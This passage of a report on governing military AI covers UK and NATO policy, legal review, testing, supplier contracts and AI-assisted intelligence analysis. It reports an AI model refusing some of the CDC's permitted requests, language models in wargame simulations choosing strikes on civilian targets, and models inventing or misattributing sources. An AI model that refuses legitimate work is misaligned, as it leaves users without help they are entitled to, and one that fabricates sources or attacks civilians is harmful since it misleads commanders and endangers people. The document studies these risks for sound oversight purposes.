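The central role is the Responsible AI Senior Officer. Every major budget-holding organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence must appoint one. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, which covers the ministry's first progress report on the scheme, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), reports that all of them now have. When a system passes from development into operational use, the outgoing senior officer must make sure that the receiving organisation has proper accountability arrangements, and the incoming one must understand and accept the risk. JSP 936 recommends, but does not require, that large or ethically risky projects have an Ethics Manager and independent ethics assurance. The Ethics Manager may also hold another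 job, such as safety manager.

Compared with the table, the British policy is strongest on data and models. It requires projects to record the provenance of data from collection onwards and keep training, test and verification data separate. For the analysis, it requires a document made with AI to state this. If the risk is high, whoever owns the risk of the decision should have access to information on how the AI was developed and checked. Where software advises an operator, the project should identify other sources of information, a requirement similar to the analyst's need for evidence from outside the model.

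It is less specific about the individual report. JSP 936 does not prescribe a full set of roles, because projects differ too much, and leaves each senior officer to create suitable ones. That is reasonable for a whole ministry, but someone still has to fill in the rows for analysis, release and decision, and the senior officer can't do it case by case. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of newer ministry guidance, these officers are accountable for carrying out AI ethics and compliance activities in their organisations. An officer could do all of that well and still not have to explain why a particular report, such as one about eleven trucks, was wrong.

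The policy also requires projects to analyse how they divide work between people and AI, to ensure that there is "no accountability gap". In the sense of accountability used here, a ministry can do this simply by requiring a named person to explain what happened. Blaming that person is fair only if the ministry has also given them the time, knowledge and authority they need, but the ministry itself calls JSP 936 an "aiming point" that projects may not yet be able to reach.

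Under JSP 936, the level of approval for each use of AI depends on its ethical risk. Critical and severe risks go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. Major risks go to ministry-wide oversight, and moderate and minor ones stay within the organisation. The rating is based on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose the main safeguard is an analyst with 96 seconds per label. On paper her check lowers the risk, so the system might need approval only from the organisation that wants to use it, even if she catches few errors. Approvers could guard against this by first rating the system as if she caught none, then asking for evidence of how many she catches.

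## Testing, approving and buying an AI system

Before an analyst sees an AI model's yellow box around a truck, an officer has to decide that the model is good enough to use. She makes that decision weeks or months ahead, for pictures nobody has taken yet, and everyone who later uses the model's labels depends on it. To decide well, she needs a clear statement of how the model will be used, a legal opinion, test results she can trust and a contract that lets her see what the supplier changes.

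### What the six principles ask for

NATO's six principles come from the AI strategy the allies adopted in October 2021. They apply to every type of AI application at every stage of its life, and leave existing legal obligations unchanged. NATO calls them a baseline because some members already had principles of their own. The table summarises each principle and lists what the officer could ask to see before accepting the truck-labelling model.

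| Principle | What the allies committed to | Evidence for the truck model |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Developing and using AI in line with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply | A written legal opinion on this particular use, with the conditions under which it holds |
| Responsibility and accountability | Appropriate judgement and care, and clear human responsibility | Named people who know what they answer for and have the time and authority to do it |
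| Explainability and traceability | Applications that people can appropriately understand, with methods for reviewing them | A demonstration in which an analyst starts from a label on the map and finds the original picture, the model version and the score |
| Reliability | Explicit, well-defined uses, with testing for those uses throughout the system's life | Error rates on pictures like those the headquarters will receive, from testers who did not build the model |
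| Governability | Use as intended, the ability to detect unintended consequences, and the ability to switch the system off | A timed drill in which staff switch the model off and carry on working |
| Bias mitigation | Active steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data | Error rates for each region, season and vehicle type and, if a model assesses people, for each gender and ethnic group |

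The principles contain no numbers, and three of the six rely on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", as does a separate promise to carry out "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before deployment. This wording makes it easier for many governments to agree, but it also lets the owner of almost any system claim to comply. The officer therefore has to choose her own thresholds, such as letting the model label no more than 1 in 100 drilling rigs as launchers. She should write them down before the tests, because afterwards it will be tempting to choose numbers the model has already met.

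The allies also do not rank the principles. A large model may mislabel fewer trucks than a small one but be much harder to explain. If an analyst will check a warning report against the picture, the more accurate model is probably the better choice. If the analyst can't see the evidence behind an output, being able to trace the output matters more than accuracy.

### The review board

NATO set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in 2022 to turn the principles into practical checks. Each member country nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. The nominees who met in February 2023 included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethics experts, according to NATO (2023).

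The board's mandate is to write toolkits, guide the use of responsible AI in NATO's own bodies and give members a place to exchange good practice. Its main product was to be a certification standard, which NATO expected it to complete by the end of 2023. NATO describes this as a process standard, meaning that it would certify that a team had followed certain steps. A team could follow every step and still produce a model that confuses drilling rigs with launchers. A performance standard would set a maximum error rate, but nobody could write one standard for uses as different as translation and imagery analysis.

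In May 2024, slides from NATO (2024) repeated the six principles and the board's aims. NATO's revised AI strategy of that July treats certification largely as future work. It says that NATO still needs to find out which testers, laboratories and certification bodies exist before it can recommend best practice. In the strategy, NATO also calls for more standards, assessment templates and review processes, and for a testing network that uses centres affiliated with DIANA, its innovation accelerator. The strategy does not mention the review board. If NATO has since finished the certification standard, it has publicised it little.

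The mandate does not give the board the power to stop a deployment. Project owners periodically assess their own adherence to the principles, NATO's bodies are supposed to comply with the standard once it exists, and member states can use the toolkits if they wish. The mandate also requires that the board's work not "raise unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance".

There are reasons to prefer an advisory board. Project teams may tell an adviser about problems more openly than they would tell a judge, and a board on which each of 32 nominees had a veto might approve very little. But self-assessment leaves the judgement to people who want their project to succeed. NATO does not rely on self-assessment for secrecy, and a separate board had to clear NATO Maven. A commander could copy this arrangement without waiting for a new NATO body, by requiring someone outside the project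 to sign for each model before it is used.

### Defining the use

Approval starts with a statement of what the system is for, because a test can only show that a model is good enough for a particular job. "Supports intelligence analysis" is too broad to test. A better statement is "labels vehicles in daylight satellite pictures of one region, for an analyst who can see the original picture and has time to examine it."

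The statement should also list uses that the approval does not cover. People find new uses for a tool that works, and a model approved for warning reports can easily end up supplying a target list, since both uses involve detecting the same trucks. An officer who approved the model for warning reports accepted the risk that a false alarm might put an air-defence unit on alert for a night, but not the risk that the same mistake on a target list could kill the drilling crew.

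### Legal review

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the Protocol, although the United States reviews weapons under its own policy. NATO can't be a party, so the duty falls on its members. When a NATO agency buys a shared system, it is unclear which member should carry out the review. The cautious approach is for every member bound by the Protocol whose forces will act on the system's output to review it.

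Whether Article 36 covers decision-support software is disputed, and the Protocol does not define the article's terms. On a narrow reading, software that only informs people is, like binoculars, neither a weapon nor a way of fighting, so it needs no legal review. On a broader reading, a "method of warfare" includes how a force finds and chooses its targets, and software that ranks a thousand targets a day can change this more than a new missile would.

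The broader reading is more convincing for software whose mistakes can change who gets attacked. A model whose labels go onto a target list therefore needs a weapons review, but a translation tool for routine documents does not. The reviewing lawyer would have to consider how people will use the model, including whether they will have enough time and information to verify a target as the law requires. Even if Article 36 does not apply, the law still governs every attack, so a state loses little by reviewing the software anyway. NATO's lawfulness principle also covers all AI applications, whether or not they count as a means or method of warfare.

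A legal review of software goes out of date more quickly than a review of an artillery shell, because software can change after the lawyer has examined it. The lawyer's opinion should therefore name the model version and the use it covers, and lapse when either changes.

### The exclusion in the EU AI Act

Most NATO members belong to the European Union, whose AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements do not apply to AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private companies as well as armed forces. The main reasons given in the Act's preamble are that national security remains the responsibility of each member state and that public international law is the more suitable framework for military AI.

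The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so the Act can apply to the truck model if a supplier sells it to both armies and civilian border agencies. If an army lends a purely military version to the police, even temporarily, that use falls under the Act. A company that sells a general-purpose language model to civilians may have to keep technical documentation, which a military buyer can ask to see.

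So European law does not require a headquarters to test the truck model for accuracy or keep records of its outputs. The headquarters can still copy those requirements into its contract, and many suppliers will already have to meet them for civilian customers.

### Testing under realistic conditions

A realistic test uses pictures like those the headquarters will receive, from the same satellites and in the same seasons and weather. It includes vehicles that are easy to confuse, and the nets, decoys and other deceptions that an adversary will use. The testers should choose pictures that the supplier has never seen. They should also test analysts and software together at the normal pace of work, since a check that works when an analyst has an hour may fail when she has 96 seconds.

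A small test can provide much weaker evidence than it seems to. If a model mislabels a fraction *p* of drilling rigs, the chance that it labels *n* rigs in a row correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the officer wants to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. The model would have to label 299 rigs in a row correctly, because 299 is the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05. After 30 rigs without a mistake, she could be sure, with the same confidence, only that the error rate is below about 9.5 per cent. The calculation also assumes that each picture is an independent test, and she would learn little more from 299 pictures of the same rig than from one.

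If she does not have 299 suitable pictures of drilling rigs, she can still approve the model for other vehicles and require a person to identify anything that might be a rig. An analyst cannot judge how likely a particular label is to be right from even a well-measured error rate alone, because that also depends on how common launchers are.

Testers should also check whether the system refuses requests that its users need to make. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used an ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the CDC to fix this, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A military staff could have the same problem with a model that treats every question about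 explosives as suspicious, and should test for this before relying on the model.

### A test of language models in simulated conflicts

Language models are harder to test than image models because many military questions have no single right answer. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a 2025 study by Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute, instead looked at what models choose to attack. In each simulation, one model played six invented countries in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. On each turn, the model wrote out its reasoning for each country and chose up to three actions for that country from a list of 30. It then received a summary of what all the countries had done.

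Fifteen of the actions were strikes. Five were on military targets such as an airbase, five on targets with both military and civilian uses, such as a bridge or railway station, and five on civilian targets such as a hospital or refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

Two measures count the average number of strikes on civilian and dual-use targets per simulation. The other two estimate harm, using a casualty value that Drinkall gave each of these targets by averaging three real attacks on similar places. A bridge scored 5, a railway station 30 and a hospital 210. One measure averages these values over all such strikes, and the other averages the highest value from each simulation.

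| Result | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.5 (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 67% | About 33% | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average casualty value, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average casualty value, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

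Llama and Gemini were the only two models whose numbers of civilian strikes differed by a statistically significant amount. The models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes, and the region made little difference overall. Across all three models, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Asking each question only once would miss this increase, which is a good reason to test a planning tool over a long exchange.

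The share of simulations with at least one civilian strike sounds more alarming than the number of strikes. Six countries choosing three actions a turn over 14 turns can make 252 choices. Llama's average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation is about 1.4 per cent of those, and Gemini's 0.90 is about 0.4 per cent. Longer simulations would give every model more chances to choose at least one. But even a low rate would be serious in a tool that proposes strikes, because the list openly described these targets as civilian.

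The results are less useful for predicting how a staff would perform with such a tool, because the models gave orders instead of advising people, half of the available actions were strikes, and Drinkall had no human players for comparison. The labels also made the targets' status obvious. A model that never attacks a "refugee camp" might still recommend bombing a drilling yard that it has misidentified as a launcher site. The benchmark measures whether a model will attack known civilians, but a headquarters also needs to know how well the model recognises them.

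OpenAI, Google and Meta have since released more capable models, so these figures do not describe their current products. The figures may still matter for military software, because a military can run an older model on its own machines for years. NATO's operational headquarters has deployed a version of Llama, though perhaps not the one Drinkall tested. An adapted model may also behave differently from the original.

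Other researchers have tested for different risks. Drinkall adapted the simulation from one that Rivera and colleagues used in 2024 to measure how readily models escalate a crisis. A benchmark from the company Scale AI uses 400 diplomatic scenarios written by experts. In 2025, Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful targeting orders and counted how often they refused. Refusing an openly illegal order is a useful minimum, but staff officers rarely phrase a doubtful request so openly. A headquarters would learn most by running several such tests on the exact version it plans to install, using scenarios from its own region and having experienced officers do the same exercise for comparison.

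### Limits, approval and monitoring

Test results should determine the limits on use. If testers had no winter pictures, the approval should not cover winter. The platform can enforce some limits itself, for example by showing no labels in a region where nobody has tested the model. Such a limit is more reliable than one that a tired analyst has to remember from a manual.

The approval can fit on two pages. It should state the model version, the permitted uses, the measured error rates, the limits, and who can suspend the system without asking permission. It should also have an expiry date, so that someone has to decide whether to keep using the model. No one whose career depends on the project going ahead should sign it.

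Once the model is in use, analysts' corrections won't reveal the launchers it misses, so someone also has to check a random sample of pictures in which it marked nothing. The officer should also decide in advance what would make her suspend the model, such as an error rate in a monthly sample that is twice the rate in the original test. Without such a rule, headquarters staff will usually find a reason to keep using a convenient tool during a crisis.

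An update can fix one fault and introduce another. A new version might find more launchers under nets but start labelling fire engines as launchers. Testers can run both versions on the same pictures for two weeks and examine only the ones the two versions label differently. This saves a lot of work, but it can't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the testers also need pictures whose contents they already know. Some of these pictures should be new each time, in case the supplier has trained the model on the old ones.

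Changes that nobody calls an update can matter just as much, such as a lower detection threshold, a new source of pictures, or different standing instructions to a language model. But a full retest after every small change would delay fixes for known faults. A sensible rule is to run a short fixed test after each change and repeat the whole approval for a new model or a new use.

Approval may have become a formality if the certificate has no version number, the supplier wrote the only test report, or nobody can name a use that the headquarters has refused to approve.

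### The American toolkit

Since November 2023, the US defence department has had a toolkit for checking AI projects, produced by its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Breaking Defense reported a year later that versions for other users, including foreign allies, had been released or were in preparation, so changes to the toolkit could affect how other NATO members assess their systems.

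An early description of the toolkit survives in a copy of CDAO's *US Dept Defense Responsible Artificial Intelligence Toolkit* on another website. The office has since described a "Responsible AI Toolkit" and an "AI Assurance Toolkit" on two nearly identical, undated pages. The assurance page's logo file still has "rai-toolkit" in its name, which suggests that this page is the newer one.

| Subject | Early description | Responsible AI Toolkit | AI Assurance Toolkit |
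|---|---|---|---|
| Type of tool | "centralized process" | "self-evaluation resource" | "self-evaluation resource" |
| Practices to follow | "RAI best practices" | "responsible AI best practices" | "AI assurance best practices" |
| Principles to follow | "DoD AI Ethical Principles" | "DoW AI Ethical Principles" | "DoW AI Ethical Principles" |
| Problems to identify | Not stated | "potential risks and ethical considerations" | "potential risks" |

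"DoW" stands for Department of War, the current administration's name for the Department of Defense. The assurance page omits "ethical considerations" from the problems to identify and replaces "responsible AI" with "AI assurance" in the name and description. It keeps the ethical principles, and a disclaimer at the bottom still mentions "responsible adoption of AI". Determining whether project teams now have to answer different questions would require comparing the checklists inside the two toolkits, because the wording changes alone do not establish this.

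The two later versions are explicitly for self-evaluation, as are the assessments in the NATO review board's mandate. A self-evaluation tool can help a careful team find problems it would otherwise miss, but it gives outsiders little reason to trust a careless team.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department

In most military purchases, the buyer decides how to use the product. In 2026, Anthropic's limits on the use of its product led to a legal dispute with the US defence department. The disputed uses were lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, neither of which is decision support as such. But the main issues in the case were who sets limits on use and who controls updates, and a buyer of decision-support software has to settle both.

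American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited those two uses. On 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that it had three days to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. The President told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a risk under two laws. On 6 March the department ordered its staff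 to remove the products within 180 days.

Anthropic argued that its limits came from knowledge of how its models behave and fail. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and said existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. It accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued at a May hearing that a government that didn't trust the model could simply stop buying it.

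The department held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael worried that Anthropic might cause its software to stop working. He pointed to the company's ability to change the model and its safeguards, and to an executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the department, arguing that it faces operational uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

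Two courts reached different results under the two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. By then, the government had backed away from its claim that the company had secret access to deployed copies of Claude. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and noted that the department had kept negotiating with the company after calling it a threat.

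On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the law's wider definition does not require a bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but reasoned that the company shapes the model's behaviour in each new version and that the department can't use old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The dissenting judge thought the law was aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion and did not cover a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

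On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic warned in its petition that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the department's demands. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a related complaint about uncertainty for contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely. Until a court decides otherwise, the second designation stands.

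Both sides had a reasonable concern. A supplier may know better than its customer what a model can't do safely, and an elected government should not depend on a company's permission for lawful operations. These concerns conflict less when the supplier's objection is about reliability, because the buyer can test that. Testing can't settle an objection based on the supplier's values, but the company can refuse to sell and the government can buy elsewhere. Judge Lin confirmed that the department was free to choose its supplier. The courts disagreed about whether the department could also label the company a risk.

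### What a contract should secure

A headquarters has the most influence over a supplier before signing a contract. The US defence department knew that AI contracts need particular care, and in August 2025 it published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI systems. Within five months it was in dispute with Anthropic. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* concludes that the department's strategy had become conflicted.

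The contract should give the buyer testing rights, including the right to test the exact version it will use and share the results with allies. The officer responsible for the truck model also needs to know whether its training pictures included drilling rigs. A supplier may want to keep its training data secret, but it can answer that question without handing over the pictures. When the model is supplied as part of another company's platform, as Claude was for the US defence department, the buyer may have no contract with the model's maker. The platform company then has to obtain these rights and pass them on to the buyer.

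Updates should take effect only after the buyer has received a description of the changes, had enough time to test them, and agreed. The Anthropic case shows the need for this, because the company could not access or change a deployed copy of Claude but did decide how the next version would behave. A buyer can protect itself by keeping the old version available while it tests the new one, but not indefinitely, because an old model eventually falls behind and may have security faults.

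A supplier that can read an AI system's logs may learn military secrets. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitoring could not intervene. Withholding logs from the supplier protects the customer's secrets, but it also prevents the supplier from noticing misuse or a recurring fault. The buyer therefore has to appoint someone to read the logs, and agree with the supplier on a way to report faults without revealing the operation.

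Limits on use need similar attention from the buyer. Anthropic's restrictions for the department existed only in the contract. The company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model. A supplier's terms alone are therefore not a reliable safeguard against misuse. An "any lawful use" clause removes even these restrictions, leaving only the law and the buyer's own rules to limit use. An ally could sign such a clause and still honour NATO's reliability principle, which calls for explicit and well-defined uses, but only if it approves a narrower set of uses than the contract allows.

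The contract should also cover what happens when it ends. The American order gave the department's staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Replacing a language model in a planning or intelligence system requires new tests, new limits and perhaps a new legal opinion. A headquarters with a fixed deadline for this work will be tempted to reuse the old approval. It can reduce that pressure by testing a second model in advance and having staff practise working without either model.

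## Writing an intelligence assessment with AI

An approved model only puts boxes around trucks. An analyst then has to turn those boxes, and whatever else she can find out about the yard, into a few paragraphs that a commander can act on. A language model may write the first draft. Whether the analyst or the model writes it, the commander needs to know where each claim came from, how likely the main conclusion is, how good the evidence is and what else could explain it. Intelligence services had rules for this before they used AI, and they adopted some of them after serious failures.

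### The standards for any assessment

NATO staffs traditionally grade a report with a letter for the source and a number for the information. *Admiralty Scale*, a page in a public software repository, gives the wording of the grades and another name for the scale, the NATO System.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
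| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Graders should judge the letter and the number separately, since a source's reliability does not determine whether a particular report is true. F and 6 mean the grader has no basis for a judgement, which is different from a bad grade. A new informant's first claim about the yard might be F6. Graders reportedly give most reports a B2, which sounds positive without sounding overconfident, so the grades separate good reports from bad ones less well than the scale suggests.

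A 2010s draft of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* places the evaluation of reports between collation and analysis. It deliberately leaves open "who exactly does what in any given scenario". A headquarters that uses software at this stage therefore has to decide who grades the reports.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets detailed public rules for finished US intelligence assessments. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. The director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to ODNI's web page *IC Analytic Standards*. The directive does not bind NATO, but it is a useful model. It does not mention AI, so it makes no exception for AI-written text.

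For likelihood, analysts must use one of two sets of terms. This is the first set:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

"Possibly" is not in either set. If an analyst writes that the trucks are possibly launchers, one reader may think the chance is 5 per cent and another 60 per cent.

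Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen, and confidence is how well the evidence supports the analyst's estimate of that chance. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. She might also think the trucks are likely to be launchers but have low confidence in that judgment, because it is based on one picture and could change tomorrow. To avoid confusion, the directive bars analysts from combining a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

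Analysts must also distinguish information from assumptions and judgements. It is information that eleven long trucks stood in the yard at 10.40, an assumption that nobody has moved them since, and a judgement that they are launchers. If the judgement depends on the assumption, the analyst has to state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong. She should also assess plausible alternatives, here chiefly that the trucks are drilling rigs, and name signs that would favour one explanation over another, such as drilling pipe stacked beside the trucks.

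Britain's standards for intelligence analysis require it to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) traces these standards to the Butler Review of 2004. The review found that several key judgements about Iraq before the 2003 war, which British analysts had made without AI, did not properly reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them.

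### How AI strains the standards

Suppose the analyst has three items about the yard. A satellite picture from 3 March shows eleven long trucks with steel frames, which the model labels as launchers. An informant graded E4 has heard that soldiers visited. A database entry from 2019 lists the yard as army property. She asks a language model for a one-sentence summary and gets: "Eleven rocket launchers are deployed at an army yard where soldiers have been active."

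Each phrase has some basis, but the sentence states a label as fact, omits the informant's poor grade and presents a 2019 record as current. A busy editor may well prefer it because it reads more smoothly than an accurate version would.

Language models can also invent a source, or attach a real report number to a claim that the report does not support. A simple program can catch an invented report by looking up its number, but catching a false attribution takes longer because someone has to read the report. An analyst who can't read every report should start with the ones cited for claims that would change her conclusion if they were wrong.

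Grades are easy to lose when a model combines several reports in one sentence, and there is no sensible way to average an A2 and an E4. Each grade has to stay with its original report, and the reader needs to be able to see which part of the sentence depends on that report. A grade for the platform can't replace the source's grade, because an unreliable informant's rumour would then get a B for coming through a system that has usually been right.

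This requires provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what was done to it. The record often breaks when someone copies a summary into a new document, and again when a second model summarises that document. Hughes and colleagues warn that uncertainty grows when one model's output becomes another's input.

Dates cause similar trouble because one item can have several. The satellite took the picture on one day, an analyst reported it on another, and the platform may have reprocessed the record this morning. If the screen shows only the latest date, an old observation looks new. Old data reportedly contributed to the American strike on Minab, in Iran, in 2026. The observation date matters most, since ODNI lists the age of information and whether it is still current among the things an assessment may need to describe.

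AI can also make it harder to meet the requirement to use all available sources. Hughes and colleagues compare the danger to searching the same haystack repeatedly instead of looking at the whole field. If analysts are looking for launchers and a model flags a yard, the collection manager may send the satellite back there, and the new pictures may produce more flags. After a month, the analysts have a thick file on the yard and nothing on the next valley. That difference reflects where the satellite looked and may have little to do with where the launchers are. Blanchard and Taddeo (2023), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*, add that software handles structured data more easily than an informant's account or a colleague's hunch, so analysts may come to rely on what the software can process.

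A human analyst under pressure also does all of these things, and refusing to use AI has drawbacks too. Hughes and colleagues argue that ignoring tools that would find important patterns breaches the duty of comprehensive coverage. They cite an American estimate that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days of work a year on tasks such as transcription and research. If she spends some of those days reading original reports, her assessments could improve. Whether she does depends largely on what her headquarters rewards. Edmondson, a US naval intelligence analyst, argues in the essay *Judgment Under Tempo* that platforms which reward speed and legibility gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain. These pressures rarely cause an immediate error, so managers may see only that reports arrive sooner.

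Intelligence leaders have reasons to accept some of this risk. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, quotes CIA Director John Ratcliffe as saying that no approach to new technology is free of risk and that the agency has to move fast. But an agency can adopt a tool quickly and still give its analysts an hour to check its output.

AI also makes it harder to tell good assessments from bad ones. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes three tests that intelligence services have used, and finds none of them perfect. They are whether the analysis met the standards, whether it was accurate and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. The standards test is likely to become less useful, because a language model can easily put "likely" and "moderate confidence" in the right places without any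 evidence for either. A reviewer who only checks the wording would approve the result. It would be better to pick five sentences at random and trace each one back to its source.

### What a single flag is worth

Even a perfectly sourced report can mislead if the analyst misinterprets the detector's error rates. She needs to know the base rate, which is how common launchers are among all the vehicles examined.

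As an illustration, take 10,000 vehicles of which 50 are launchers. The detector finds 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else. It therefore flags 45 of the 50 launchers and 199 of the other 9,950 vehicles, which makes 244 flags. The chance that a flagged vehicle really is a launcher is

45 ÷ (45 + 199) ≈ 18 per cent.

In the directive's terms, a flagged truck is "very unlikely" to be a launcher, even though the screen labels it "launcher". The flag is a reason to look again, but it is not enough to report the truck as a launcher. It raises the chance from 0.5 per cent to 18 per cent, and analysts who examine the 244 flagged vehicles instead of all 10,000 will still be looking at 45 of the 50 launchers.

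The same detector produces very different results in different places:

| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is right | Term for that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | About 200 | 4% | Almost no chance |
| 50 | 45 | 199 | 18% | Very unlikely |
| 200 | 180 | 196 | 48% | Roughly even chance |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 100 | 98% | Almost certain |

The last row might describe a known missile base, or a set of test pictures in which half the vehicles are launchers. A supplier who tests the model on such a set can truthfully report that 98 per cent of its flags were right. An analyst who applies that figure to ordinary traffic will greatly overestimate how many of the model's flags are right.

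Nobody knows the exact base rate. The analyst can estimate it from how many launchers the adversary probably owns and how many similar trucks work in the region, then try a higher and a lower figure. If her conclusion changes from "very unlikely" to "roughly even chance", the reader should know that it depends on this estimate.

Suppose she has a second source, such as an informant unconnected with the satellite picture. This source is ten times more likely to report a launcher when one is there than when one is not. For example, it might report 60 per cent of real launchers and wrongly report 6 per cent of other vehicles. Of the 244 flagged vehicles, it would report 27 of the 45 launchers and about 12 of the 199 others. A vehicle that both sources report has a 27 in 39 (about 69 per cent) chance of being a launcher, which makes it "likely".

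The general rule is to multiply the odds by the strength of the new evidence. After the flag the odds are 45 to 199, and the second source raises them to 450 to 199. But if the second report is based on the same image, it would have arrived whether or not the truck was a launcher, so it multiplies the odds by one and the chance stays at 18 per cent.

Many cases fall between these two. A picture of the yard taken the next day is a separate observation, but if the model mistook a drilling frame for a launching frame on Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday. A language model's summary that "confirms" the detector's label adds nothing if the label was in the material it summarised. The eleven flags in the yard are not eleven separate pieces of evidence either, because the trucks look alike, and if one is a drilling rig, the others probably are too. The analyst should ask whether both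 sources could be wrong for the same reason.

### One report arriving through several allies

AI adds new ways for an analyst to count one observation more than once. For example, one ally's model flags some trucks, and that ally releases a report. A second ally's analyst cites the report in a longer assessment. A third ally's language model summarises that assessment and leaves out the citation. All three documents reach NATO's platform, where an analyst could mistake them for separate observations even though nobody has lied or broken a rule.

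A NATO analyst who sees the three documents may raise the information's rating from 3, "possibly true", to 1, "confirmed by other sources". If the original flag came back through three allies and she treated each return as an independent source of the strength described above, her estimate would rise from 18 per cent to 99.6 per cent, although nobody had looked at the yard again.

Analysts could sometimes tell that reports had been copied, because the copies often shared an odd phrase or a misspelt place name. Language models remove such clues when they paraphrase or translate. But software could compare thousands of reports for matching times, coordinates and picture details, which no person has time to do. Hughes and colleagues' interviewees thought that AI could help validate sources by flagging abnormalities in their reporting. A headquarters could use AI to check whether reports share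 an origin before using it to look for agreement between them.

A more reliable remedy would be for the state that makes an observation to assign it a random number, which every later report, summary or translation would have to include. Two reports with the same number would count as one. The number need not reveal which country made the observation or how, so it could be compatible with NATO's secrecy about sources. It would still reveal that two allies had shared something, and some may object to that.

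The number would also disappear whenever someone retold a report from memory. The safe rule is to assume that reports without a number share an origin until the sender confirms that they do not. The analyst will sometimes undervalue real confirmation as a result, which could delay a justified warning in an emergency. She can reduce the delay by asking each ally whether its report rests on its own observation, which the ally can answer without exposing a source.

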